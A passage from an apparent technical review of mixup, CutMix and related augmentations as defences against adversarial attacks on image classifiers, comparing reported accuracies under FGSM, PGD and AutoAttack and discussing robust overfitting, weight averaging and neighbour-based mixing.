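For this η, the second-order part of the mixup loss is also at least as large as that of the adversarial loss. This proves the theorem that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss, averaged over the training examples. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

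### How large is the protected radius?

To state one budget for the whole training set, Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the smallest cosine of any training example, R. They also assume a number c such that every input has a root-mean-square pixel value of at least c. The theorem then covers every attack that changes each pixel by at most

ε = R · c · E[1 − λ]

They measured R in a small experiment with 100 random points in ten dimensions and a network with two hidden layers. It rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 afterwards. Suppose R has that value for an image classifier, and c is 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the radius is

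0.061 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0041

or about one of the 255 brightness steps, compared with the eight that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. With α = 0.2, the share E[1 − λ] is only 1/7, so with the same R the radius shrinks to less than half a step. A very large α raises the share only to 1/2 and the radius to about one and a half steps.

Using 0.061 for images is probably generous, because the cosine between two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions is typically about 0.018, and R is the smallest value over all the training examples. But R is a pessimistic summary. The theorem gives each example its own radius, and several points in the small experiment had cosines above 0.8.

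Even inside the radius, the bound may be too high to ensure correct answers. Liu and colleagues prove that with α = 1 and C equally common classes, the mixup loss cannot fall below (C − 1)/(2C), because no classifier can predict a mixed label with certainty. With two classes, this minimum is 0.25. A wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. So even if both Taylor approximations were exact and the mixup loss reached its minimum, the bound would not rule out an attacker fooling the classifier on up to 0.25/0.69, or about 36%, of the training examples.

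The approximations also limit the result. A Taylor expansion is reliable close to the starting point, but mixup moves an image a third of the way to another image on average, and that path is likely to cross many of a ReLU network's flat pieces. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found the approximation close to the true mixup loss for logistic regression and a two-layer network on a simple two-dimensional dataset. The theorem also requires the classifier to get every training example right, and applies only to those examples. They conclude that mixup alone can help against small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and leave combining it with adversarial training, the subject of the next section, to future work.

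### One-step and many-step attacks

The first experiments showed a large difference between the two kinds of attack. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. They attacked the networks with FGSM and a ten-step version of it, changing each pixel by at most 4. In the black-box test, they computed the adversarial examples on one of the ordinary networks and tested them on the other two networks.

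| Attack | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7% | 75.2% |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Black-box, one step | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Black-box, ten steps | 57.3% | 40.9% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues described the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM. This matches the ratio of the two networks' accuracies on the attacked images, which were 24.8% for the mixup network and 9.3% for the ordinary one. Such a ratio can look impressive even when both accuracies are low. Under the ten-step attack, the accuracies were 0.4% and 0.1%, so the same calculation would make mixup four times more robust, although both networks failed on almost every image. They acknowledge that neither network resists this attack. When they counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five, the mixup network did slightly worse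 under ten steps, with an error of 95.8% compared with 93.4%.

The black-box results look better, but the comparison probably favours mixup. The substitute network had ordinary training, like the baseline, and adversarial examples may transfer more easily between networks trained the same way. A fairer comparison would also use a substitute trained with mixup, since an attacker who knew about the defence could build one.

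Verma and colleagues saw an even larger benefit against FGSM on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For comparison, they quoted Mądry and colleagues' results for training on seven-step PGD examples.

| Training | FGSM accuracy, CIFAR-10 | FGSM accuracy, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.32% | 21.49% |
| Mixup | 71.51% | 56.98% |
| Manifold mixup | 77.50% | 65.91% |
| Seven-step PGD | 56.10% | 72.80% |

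Verma and colleagues also report that manifold mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD and other multi-step attacks, although mixing looks like a better defence than adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 column and requires much less computation. They had expected no significant improvement against these attacks, because mixing covers only the directions from one example to another, whereas an attacker can move in any direction.

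In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), Yang, Khanna and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with mixup had 96.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 6.3% when each pixel could change by up to 4 brightness levels, and to 2.0% when the limit was 8. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the same attacks was 0.1% and 0.0%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples had 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8.

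Gradient masking could explain good results against FGSM and poor results against PGD. Verma and colleagues checked for it with a test proposed by Athalye and colleagues, an attack with no limit on perturbation size. After 200 steps, it reduced accuracy to 1% for mixup and 0% for manifold mixup, so the gradients were good enough to guide a long attack. But FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it can miss adversarial examples if the direction that raises the loss changes farther from that image. The check therefore makes severe masking unlikely, but it doesn't show that a high FGSM score reflects robustness.

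Researchers still use FGSM to compare mixing methods. *S²-FracMix* (2026) introduces a method that had an FGSM error of 72.52% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. CutMix had an error of 88.24%, and AdAutoMix, the best of the earlier methods in that comparison, had 75.66%. The new method also had the highest clean accuracy, at 82.74%. However, an FGSM error above 70% is high, and in the older experiments even much larger gains against one-step attacks disappeared under multi-step ones.

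### Mixing without flips and rotations

Most training pipelines for images include simple changes such as flips, crops and small rotations. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies had tested mixing only on top of these classical augmentations, and usually at a single rate, so the effect of mixing itself was unclear. They tested mixup, manifold mixup, CutMix, CutOut (which blanks out a square patch of the image) and the addition of images from a generative model. They used each method both alone and with the classical augmentations, and applied it to between 10% and 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with three runs for each setting, but had generated images only for CIFAR-10.

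The attack was PGD with 100 steps. In the main tests, it could change each pixel by at most 1/255, or move the whole image by a distance of at most 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Mixup, manifold mixup and CutMix, used alone, all made the networks clearly less robust than training with no augmentation. Robustness fell further as the share of mixed examples increased. CutMix and manifold mixup also improved accuracy on clean images, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

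Classifiers trained with any combination of mixing and the classical augmentations (flips, crops and rotations) were more robust than those trained without augmentation. However, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues rated the improvement as large for the classical augmentations alone and as small when mixup, manifold mixup or CutMix was added. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the classical augmentations, and adding mixtures appears to reduce it, although the researchers conclude that mixing improves robustness only in such combinations.

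This does not contradict the earlier gains against FGSM. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used flips and crops for both kinds of network on ImageNet, so these classical augmentations cannot explain the difference between the networks. The attack more likely explains the disagreement, since Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used 100 steps and the earlier gains appeared under a single step.

The main tests used small perturbation budgets because every network failed at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, every training method had an error of about 98% or more at 4/255 and more than 99% at 8/255. None of these networks, including those trained with classical augmentations, is robust by the standards of RobustBench. The study shows which methods make a fragile network slightly more or less fragile, but it tested only small images and one network design.

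To find the cause of the harm, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues first measured each classifier's roughness, the share of random points at a fixed distance from a test image that the classifier labels differently from the image itself. Rougher classifiers were more vulnerable to PGD, and mixing alone made classifiers rougher. But roughness is only an approximate guide to vulnerability. At a distance of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the label changed at only about 0.3% to 1% of the random points, while PGD within the same distance caused errors on roughly 50% to 90% of the images.

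The second measurement concerned non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people and that an attacker can exploit. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues took 10,000 images built to contain mainly such features, 10,000 built to contain mainly robust ones, and 10,000 augmented images. They used another network to find each augmented image's nearest neighbour among all three sets. The neighbour was in the non-robust set for 53% of mixup images, 54% of CutMix images and 13% of images with classical augmentations. The researchers suggest that mixing exposes the network to misleading patterns.

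The evidence for this is weak, because CutMix also had the largest share of neighbours in the robust set (30%, compared with 9% for the classical augmentations). Mixed images may differ more from one another, so fewer of their nearest neighbours are other mixed images. That share was 16% for CutMix and 27% for mixup, but 78% for the classical augmentations.

Wrong labels are another possible cause of the harm. But the decline in clean accuracy that Liu and colleagues found with long training is unlikely to explain much of it, because that decline began at about 200 passes through the data, which is when Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues stopped training.

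### Does a thicker boundary protect?

Yang and colleagues offer a more favourable account of mixing. They look at how quickly a classifier's confidence changes as an input crosses the decision boundary. They draw a line from a training image to an adversarial example of another class and, at each point, subtract the new class's probability from the original's. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line where this difference lies between two chosen values. They mostly used 0 and 0.75, so they measured the distance from the boundary to the point where the original class leads by 0.75.

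Mixup thickens the boundary almost by design, since it trains the probabilities to change evenly between examples. Suppose the difference between two classes' probabilities has to fall from 1 to −1 along a line of fixed length. Where it falls steeply, the boundary is thin for that range of values. A constant rate of fall makes the thinnest part as thick as possible, and Yang and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest mixup loss is optimal in this sense.

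Yang and colleagues also measured boundary thickness on CIFAR-10 with several network designs. The boundary was thickest with mixup, thinner with ordinary training with weight decay, and thinnest with training without weight decay. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and other everyday damage followed the same order. Hanselle and colleagues also found that mixup helped on such images. In a separate experiment, adversarially trained networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy. The margin, which is the distance from an image to the boundary, did not distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones, although Yang and colleagues could only approximate it.

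A linear example shows why a thick boundary may still fail to stop an attacker. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, the thickness between 0 and 0.75 is

1.95 / ‖w‖

Halving all the weights and the added constant doubles the thickness. It also halves every score, which makes the classifier less confident, but no score changes sign, so every answer stays the same and the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. Thickness can therefore increase without any gain in robust accuracy. Since mixup trains networks to be less confident between classes, some of the extra thickness may come only from this lower confidence. The 2.0% accuracy under PGD came from Yang and colleagues' own mixup network.

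The two groups also disagree about how mixup affects non-robust features. Yang and colleagues attacked a source network, labelled each altered image with the wrong class that the attack aimed at, and trained a new network on these images. If the new network does well on clean test images, the perturbations must contain patterns that really predict the classes. The new network did worse when the source network had a thicker boundary, as with mixup. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixup reduces reliance on non-robust features, whereas Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues link mixup to more of them. Both results could hold, because the first comes from the perturbations that fool a trained network and the second from the training images.

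Yang and colleagues used their account to design a variant, noisy mixup. With some probability, it replaces one of the two images in a pair with random noise and labels the noise as an extra class, "NONE", which is the eleventh class on CIFAR-10. They aimed to thicken the boundary between real images and everything else, as well as the boundaries between classes.

Noisy mixup raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 2.0% to 11.7% at a budget of 8 brightness steps per pixel, and from 6.3% to 25.7% at a budget of 4. Against adversarial examples transferred from another network, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 78.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. The PGD results varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 5.0 points. Even so, noisy mixup clearly improved on plain mixup against a multi-step attack, without any adversarial examples in training. At the larger budget,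 though, its accuracy was only about a quarter of what Mądry and colleagues' network kept under 20 steps.

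## Do mixing and other augmentations help when added to adversarial training?

Mixing and other augmentations can help, mainly when training also keeps a running average of the network's parameters. Unlike mixing alone, adversarial training protects against multi-step attacks. But as training goes on, the robustness gained on training images stops carrying over to new images, and mixing can reduce this problem.

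### Robust overfitting

An ordinary network can usually train until it makes no errors on its training images without losing accuracy on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training lowers accuracy on perturbed test images. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. This decline, called robust overfitting, appeared on every dataset they tried.

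| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES also lost robust accuracy during training, falling from 55.9% to 49.4% in Rice and colleagues' reproduction. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the decline and reduced peak robust accuracy. Larger networks were more robust overall, but their robust accuracy also declined.

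The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the version that did best on the test set itself.

They then tested whether augmentation could replace early stopping or add to it. With the best settings they found, robust accuracy at the end of training was 50.9% for mixup and 51.2% for cutout, both below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. Using the best checkpoint from each run raised these to 53.7% and 53.3%, so augmentation added almost nothing to early stopping. Weak settings did not stop the overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from learning enough. Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by an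 ordinary classifier, the best robust accuracy was 59.8%.

### How weight averaging reversed the result

A year later, Rebuffi and colleagues showed that the same augmentations do help if the network under test uses averaged parameters. Let θ stand for the parameters in training and θ′ for their running average. After every training step, the average changes to

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training continues from θ, and θ′ is used only for testing. Rebuffi and colleagues set τ to 0.999, so the average covers about the last 1,000 steps, or roughly ten passes through the data in their setup.

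They trained with TRADES for 400 passes and used early stopping in every run. Most experiments used a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million parameters. The test combined two attacks from AutoAttack with a third that targets specific wrong classes. The baseline augmentation was padding and cropping, which adds a four-pixel border to the image and crops a random 32-by-32 square from the result. Without averaging, this raised robust accuracy from 42.27% with no augmentation to 53.66%.

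Averaging raised the baseline only slightly, to 54.44%. With averaging, CutMix gained 3.06 points over this baseline and mixup 0.91. The benefit of CutMix held across network sizes, though it lowered clean accuracy on the smallest network:

| Network, with averaging | Clean, crop only | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crop only | Robust, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
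| Wide, 28 layers | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| Wide, 70 layers | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The 60.07% was the best result at the time for a network trained without outside data. The 28-layer network gained 1.75 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.00 on Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.49 on SVHN. Rebuffi and colleagues had expected little gain on SVHN because its photographs often show several digits, and a pasted patch can make it unclear which digit the label refers to.

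Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging the parameters of several versions of a network has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions, because adversarially trained networks are close to linear in their parameters over short distances. This helps if the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. They compared three versions saved 2,000 steps apart late in one run. The versions' robust accuracies were 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%, yet on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

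Robust overfitting makes weight averaging less effective because the later versions of the network are worse and drag the average down. With cropping alone, the best decay rate τ was 0.9925, which averages over only about the last 133 steps. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as τ increased to 0.999, the largest value tested. CutMix therefore helps mainly by making the successive versions worth averaging. Without averaging, a single CutMix network scored about 52.5%, lower than cropping alone, which also explains why Rice and colleagues saw no benefit.

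### Why mixup helps less than CutMix

Mixup also prevents the late decline in robust accuracy, so overfitting cannot explain its smaller gain. Rebuffi and colleagues varied α, which controls how thoroughly mixup blends the images. After averaging, robust accuracy was 55.61% with α = 0.1, 55.27% with α = 0.5 and 53.75% with α = 1.4. Rice and colleagues had found α = 1.4 best for the end of training, but here it did worse than cropping alone, which reached 54.44%. In a finer sweep, robust accuracy peaked at α = 0.2, where most mixtures are close to a single image. Overfitting returns if α is too small, while at larger values the network underfits, failing to learn even the training images well.

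CutMix and cutout both worked best with a large window, 20 pixels wide, which covers about 39% of a CIFAR-10 image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust networks need intact low-level features, such as edges and textures. Blending two photographs damages these features everywhere, while pasting a patch leaves them intact on both sides of its border. They also found that inverting the colours or reducing the number of brightness levels lowered robustness, which fits this idea but does not prove it.

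These results are consistent with the poor results for mixing alone, because PGD adversarial training still provides the protection and mixing only helps it carry over to test images. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2022) tested mixup with and without adversarial training on the same network design. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.73% with mixup alone and 45.11% with both.

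### Attacking first, then mixing

Lamb and colleagues wanted to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Each training step of their method goes as follows:

1. Mix the clean images in pairs, mix their labels by the same weight, and compute the loss.
2. Attack each unmixed image with seven-step PGD, using its own label.
3. Mix the resulting adversarial images in pairs, mix their labels, and compute the loss.
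4. Average the two losses and update the parameters.

Mixup and manifold mixup gave similar results when used for the mixing. On CIFAR-10 with a wide network, adversarial training on equal parts clean and adversarial images reached 87.68% clean accuracy, and adding mixup raised this to 93.55%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD stayed at about 45.1%.

The results were less favourable under AutoAttack. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 37.44% to 33.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 85.88% to 89.88%. Lamb and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, using transferred examples, unlimited budgets and attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and found no sign of it. Their network resisted the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older optimisation-based method, better than a network trained with plain adversarial training.

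Perturbing the images before mixing them may explain part of the trade-off. Suppose two perturbations both use the full budget in every pixel value and have the same sign in half of them. In an even mixture, they add up to the full budget in that half and cancel in the other half. The network then trains against a weaker perturbation, whose parts PGD chose for the separate images rather than the mixture. This fits Lamb and colleagues' other results, from tests with different budgets. Mixup raised accuracy from 71.46% to 74.43% with a budget of 2 brightness steps, but lowered it from 25.34% to 21.51% with a budget of 10.

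They also extend Zhang and colleagues' theorem about mixup. Under similar approximations, the loss on mixed adversarial images is an upper bound on the loss when a small extra perturbation is added to the PGD perturbation. Like the original, the result applies to training images that the network already classifies correctly, so it doesn't contradict the drop under AutoAttack on test images.

### Mixing an image with its own adversarial copy

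Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, never mix two different photographs. Their method attacks an image x with ten-step PGD to find a perturbation δ, then extends it by a factor γ to a point they call the adversarial vertex:

vertex = x + γ · δ

On CIFAR-10, γ is 2, so the vertex lies at twice the normal budget. Each training input is a uniformly random point on the line between x and the vertex, so about half of the inputs lie outside the budget.

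The label becomes less certain along this line. The correct class has probability 1 at the original image, 0.55 at the ordinary adversarial example halfway along, and 0.1 at the vertex. The other nine classes share the rest equally, so at the vertex all ten classes are equally likely. The aim is to stop the network from fitting the training perturbations too closely.

Lee and colleagues tested a wide network against FGSM, PGD, adversarial examples transferred from other networks, and PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. This loss compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes.

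| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | 20 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| PGD with softened labels | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

The middle row shows training without mixing, where the labels give the correct class a probability of 0.8 throughout. This achieves about half of the full method's gain under the Carlini–Wagner loss, so much of the benefit may come from the labels. The full method gained 11.9 points under ordinary PGD but only 6.3 under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Lee and colleagues noticed this gap and warned that the method may not withstand attacks unlike the one used in training.

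They then combined it with Feature Scatter, a defence that accounts for the relations among a batch's images when perturbing them, and reported 82.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD. There are good reasons to doubt that figure. It depended heavily on the label settings, and other choices gave between 53.42% and 78.70%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under FGSM was slightly higher than clean accuracy, so the attack was not making the images harder to classify. Lamb and colleagues later tested Feature Scatter by itself on a ResNet-18 and measured 50.52% accuracy under seven-step PGD and 32.66% under AutoAttack.

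### Searching between two images

*Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) optimizes the adversarial perturbations and the mixing weight together. The method draws two images and a mixing weight λ, and gives each image its own random perturbation within the budget. At each PGD step, it mixes the two perturbed images and measures how far the network's prediction is from the mixed label. It then backpropagates through the mixing formula and changes both perturbations to increase that distance. It also adjusts λ, within limits that keep one image dominant. The network trains on the final mixture, with a label mixed by the same λ.

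Perturbing an image towards or away from the image it is mixed with changes where the mixture lies between the two, so the mixture's label could be slightly wrong. Bunk and colleagues instead computed the label from the mixture's position on the line between the two perturbed images. On a larger network, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 52.64% to 52.69%.

Their main comparison used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The AutoAttack column comes from a version of the test that takes less compute, which differed from the full test by only 0.1 points on their best network.

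| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without mixing | 83.3% | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5% | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Joint search | 79.8% | 54.0% | 48.7% |

The joint search gained 4.2 points under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy. On the larger network, the gain under AutoAttack was 0.7 points. AutoAttack is a strong test and these gains are real, but they are small compared with those Rebuffi and colleagues obtained from CutMix and averaging.

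Bunk and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger search region, but the region can be larger only if λ is free to vary. If λ is fixed, the change to the mixture is a weighted average of the two perturbations. This average stays within the budget and can produce any allowed change to the mixture, so the joint search covers exactly the same images as mixing first and attacking afterwards. With λ fixed, the joint search still scored 48.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 47.1% for mixing first, so most of its lead over that method must come from something else, such as details of the optimisation or chance.

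### Should one mix clean or adversarial images?

In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) tested several augmentations in two orders, mixing either clean images before the attack or adversarial images after it. They trained a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD.

| Augmentation | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
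| None | 74.91% | 42.13% | 40.64% |
| Mixup of clean images | 62.66% | 40.89% | 46.29% |
| Mixup of adversarial images | 73.98% | 39.87% | 40.31% |
| CutMix of clean images | 62.63% | 40.72% | 48.35% |
| CutMix of adversarial images | 72.15% | 40.61% | 44.14% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that mixing clean images gives more robustness but lowers clean accuracy more. Clean accuracy does fall by about 12 points, but the gain in robustness is doubtful because an attacker can choose the stronger attack. When each network is scored on the stronger of the two attacks, all five score between 39.9% and 40.9%. Cutout did worse in either order, scoring 36.49% under PGD when applied to clean images and 27.61% when applied to adversarial ones.

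These results agree with Bunk and colleagues', in which mixing first also lowered clean accuracy more. They are weak evidence about CutMix in a large network with averaging, because Huang and colleagues' network was far smaller than Rebuffi and colleagues', and a small network has trouble fitting adversarial examples even without augmentation. Huang and colleagues also changed the loss function whenever they mixed the labels, so their comparison with no augmentation does not isolate the effect of mixing.

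### Combining several augmentations

Later researchers designed augmentation schemes specifically for adversarial training, often to resist everyday image damage as well as attacks. *AugRmixAT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes three versions of every batch: the original images, copies altered by random chains of operations such as rotation and contrast changes, and adversarial copies made with the kind of PGD attack that TRADES uses. It then picks one of four mixing techniques at random, among them mixup and CutMix, and applies it to all three versions with the same image pairings and mixing weights.

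The mixed label applies directly only to the mixed originals. For the other two versions, the loss penalises any difference between the network's predictions and those for the mixed originals. The weight on the adversarial part works like the trade-off weight in TRADES. On CIFAR-10 with a wide network, Liu and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | 20 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss |
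|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.06% | 59.04% | 51.11% | 50.81% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 95.27% | 86.59% | 53.49% | 54.15% |
| AugRmixAT, adversarial weight 1 | 98.17% | 88.01% | 53.21% | 54.33% |
| AugRmixAT, adversarial weight 32 | 89.14% | 65.88% | 57.50% | 56.47% |

With the low weight, the error rate averaged 7.56% across 19 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and fog, compared with 22.40% for PGD training and 22.71% for ordinary training. This is the scheme's clearest advantage, since PGD training hardly improved on ordinary training on damaged images.

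The adversarial results need more caution. Under Liu and colleagues' ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network kept 62.13% accuracy, more than it did under one-step FGSM. When a one-step attack beats a many-step one, it can be a sign of gradient masking, but the likely cause here is that the PGD steps were so small that ten of them could barely reach the edge of the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 tests also included transferred examples, but not AutoAttack, under which interpolated adversarial training had lost its apparent advantage.

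### Hard examples as a cause of robust overfitting

Augmentation can reduce robust overfitting, but that does not explain why the overfitting happens. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that it happens because adversarial training makes difficult images much harder to learn and the network ends up memorising their labels, which does not help it with new images.

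A simple two-class classifier shows why attacks affect hard images more than easy ones. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the image's score, and the error is one minus this probability. An easy image with a score of 5 has an error of 0.007, and a hard image with a score of 1 has an error of 0.27. If an attack lowers both scores by 1, the errors rise to 0.018 and 0.50. The hard image's error rises by 0.23, about 20 times as much as the easy image's. Images with larger errors also change the parameters more during training, so the attack gives hard images more influence. Lee and colleagues prove this more generally for linear classifiers, as long as the perturbation is not too large, and show that the gap widens as the perturbation budget grows.

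They then looked for the same pattern in deep networks on CIFAR-10. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and compared the hardest 10,000 with the easiest 10,000. In adversarial training, when the learning rate dropped at pass 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hard images and to fall rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only marginally after the drop. Both the late learning of hard images and the fall in test accuracy were stronger with larger budgets.

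This timing alone doesn't prove that the hard images cause the decline, since the lower learning rate affects everything at once. Removing the images is a more direct test. After 100 passes, Lee and colleagues either continued with the full training set or dropped hard images from it. Dropping them improved test accuracy in both kinds of training, but more in adversarial training.

If memorisation causes the decline, that could also explain why CutMix prevents it. CutMix pastes in a different patch each time and changes the label to match, so the network rarely trains on the same version of a hard image twice. Early stopping would work because it ends training before the network has memorised many of these images.

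Removing hard images gets rid of some that are mislabelled or unrepresentative, but it also discards unusual examples that the network needs. Lee and colleagues found no practical way to choose the best cut-off. They propose keeping all the images and softening each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. An easy image keeps a nearly certain label, while a hard one gets a lower target probability for its class, which makes the network less likely to memorise it. They report that this improved robustness on several datasets and with several adversarial training methods.

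## How can a training point's neighbours be used?

In this field, an input's neighbourhood can mean either the region of allowed changes around it, which for text is often a set of synonym substitutions, or the other training examples near it. Neighbourhood-aware training relies on these nearby examples. They are real inputs with their own labels, so they carry information that a single example lacks, such as how close the nearest other class is and in which direction.

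### Finding the neighbours

The simplest measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance between two images' pixel values, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It needs no trained network, and a program can compute every image's neighbours once and store them. But it is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Moving an object a few pixels changes many values, while images of a bird and an aeroplane against the same blue sky can be close together. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, gave each test image the label of the training image closest to it in pixels. The label was right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

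The alternative is to compare features, the internal numbers a network computes from an image. *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that an average of two images' features often corresponds to a plausible image, unlike an average of their pixels. In *Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* (2023), Wei, Zhou and Wu searched for each image's neighbours in the features of a network while it trained. The neighbours were random at first, but eventually more than 90% had the same label as the image, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

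Feature distances can be unreliable because a vulnerable network can map an adversarial example to features far from the original's, among those of another class, even though the two images are almost identical in pixels. The features also change during training, so the search for neighbours has to be repeated or updated. To save time, many methods search only the current batch. The nearest image from another class may then not be very near, since a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 115 images from other classes, compared with 45,000 in the whole training set.

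### Mixing only with nearby examples

One reason to mix neighbours is that in random-pair mixup, the label of a mixture can conflict with the label of a real example at the same place. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with red examples at 0 and 2 and a blue one at 1. An even mixture of the two red examples lands on 1 with the label red. Guo and colleagues trained another network to learn which mixtures to avoid. Mixing examples that are close together is a simpler remedy, since a short line between two examples is less likely to pass through another class.

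Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had already tried this when they introduced mixup. They found the 200 nearest neighbours of each CIFAR-10 training image and mixed the image with one of them at random. They tested each version with two strengths of weight decay and measured the error on clean images:

| Mixing partner | Error, weight decay 0.0001 | Error, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.53% | 5.18% |
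| One of the 200 nearest, same class | 5.45% | 5.52% |
| One of the 200 nearest, any class | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Random image, any class | 4.24% | 4.68% |

Random partners were clearly better than neighbours. With the stronger weight decay, mixing neighbours was no better than not mixing at all. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues concluded that random pairs from all classes regularise the network most strongly. On CIFAR-10, any harm from conflicting labels seems smaller than the benefit of covering the space between distant images.

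Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022), in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*, kept the random pairs but gave distant ones less influence. Their method, local mixup, multiplies the loss on each mixture by

exp(−κ · d)

where d is the pixel distance between the two original images and κ sets how quickly the weight falls. With κ = 0 this is ordinary mixup. The clean error on CIFAR-10 was 4.98% without mixing, 4.13% with mixup and 4.03% with local mixup. On Fashion-MNIST, where mixup raised the error from 6.20% to 6.36%, local mixup lowered it to 5.97%. Baena and colleagues chose κ by its test error, which makes these small gains look somewhat better than they are.

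The best κ on CIFAR-10 was 0.003. In another experiment on this dataset by Baena and colleagues, a distance limit of 50 excluded no pairs. If the same scale applies, even the most distant pairs kept a weight of at least exp(−0.15), or 86% of the weight of two identical images, so the best version was hardly local. They also tried stricter versions that discarded all pairs beyond a fixed distance or outside each image's nearest neighbours. On the image datasets, these did not beat mixup, and in some cases they did not even beat training without mixing. Strict locality helped on an artificial dataset of two coiled spirals, where a line between distant points of one spiral easily crosses the other.

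A third approach, k-mixup, chooses the partners for a whole group of examples together. Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, describe these steps:

1. Draw two random sets of k training examples.
2. Pair each example in one set with an example in the other, so that the sum of the squared distances over all pairs is as small as possible.
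3. Draw a mixing weight, then mix each pair and its labels.

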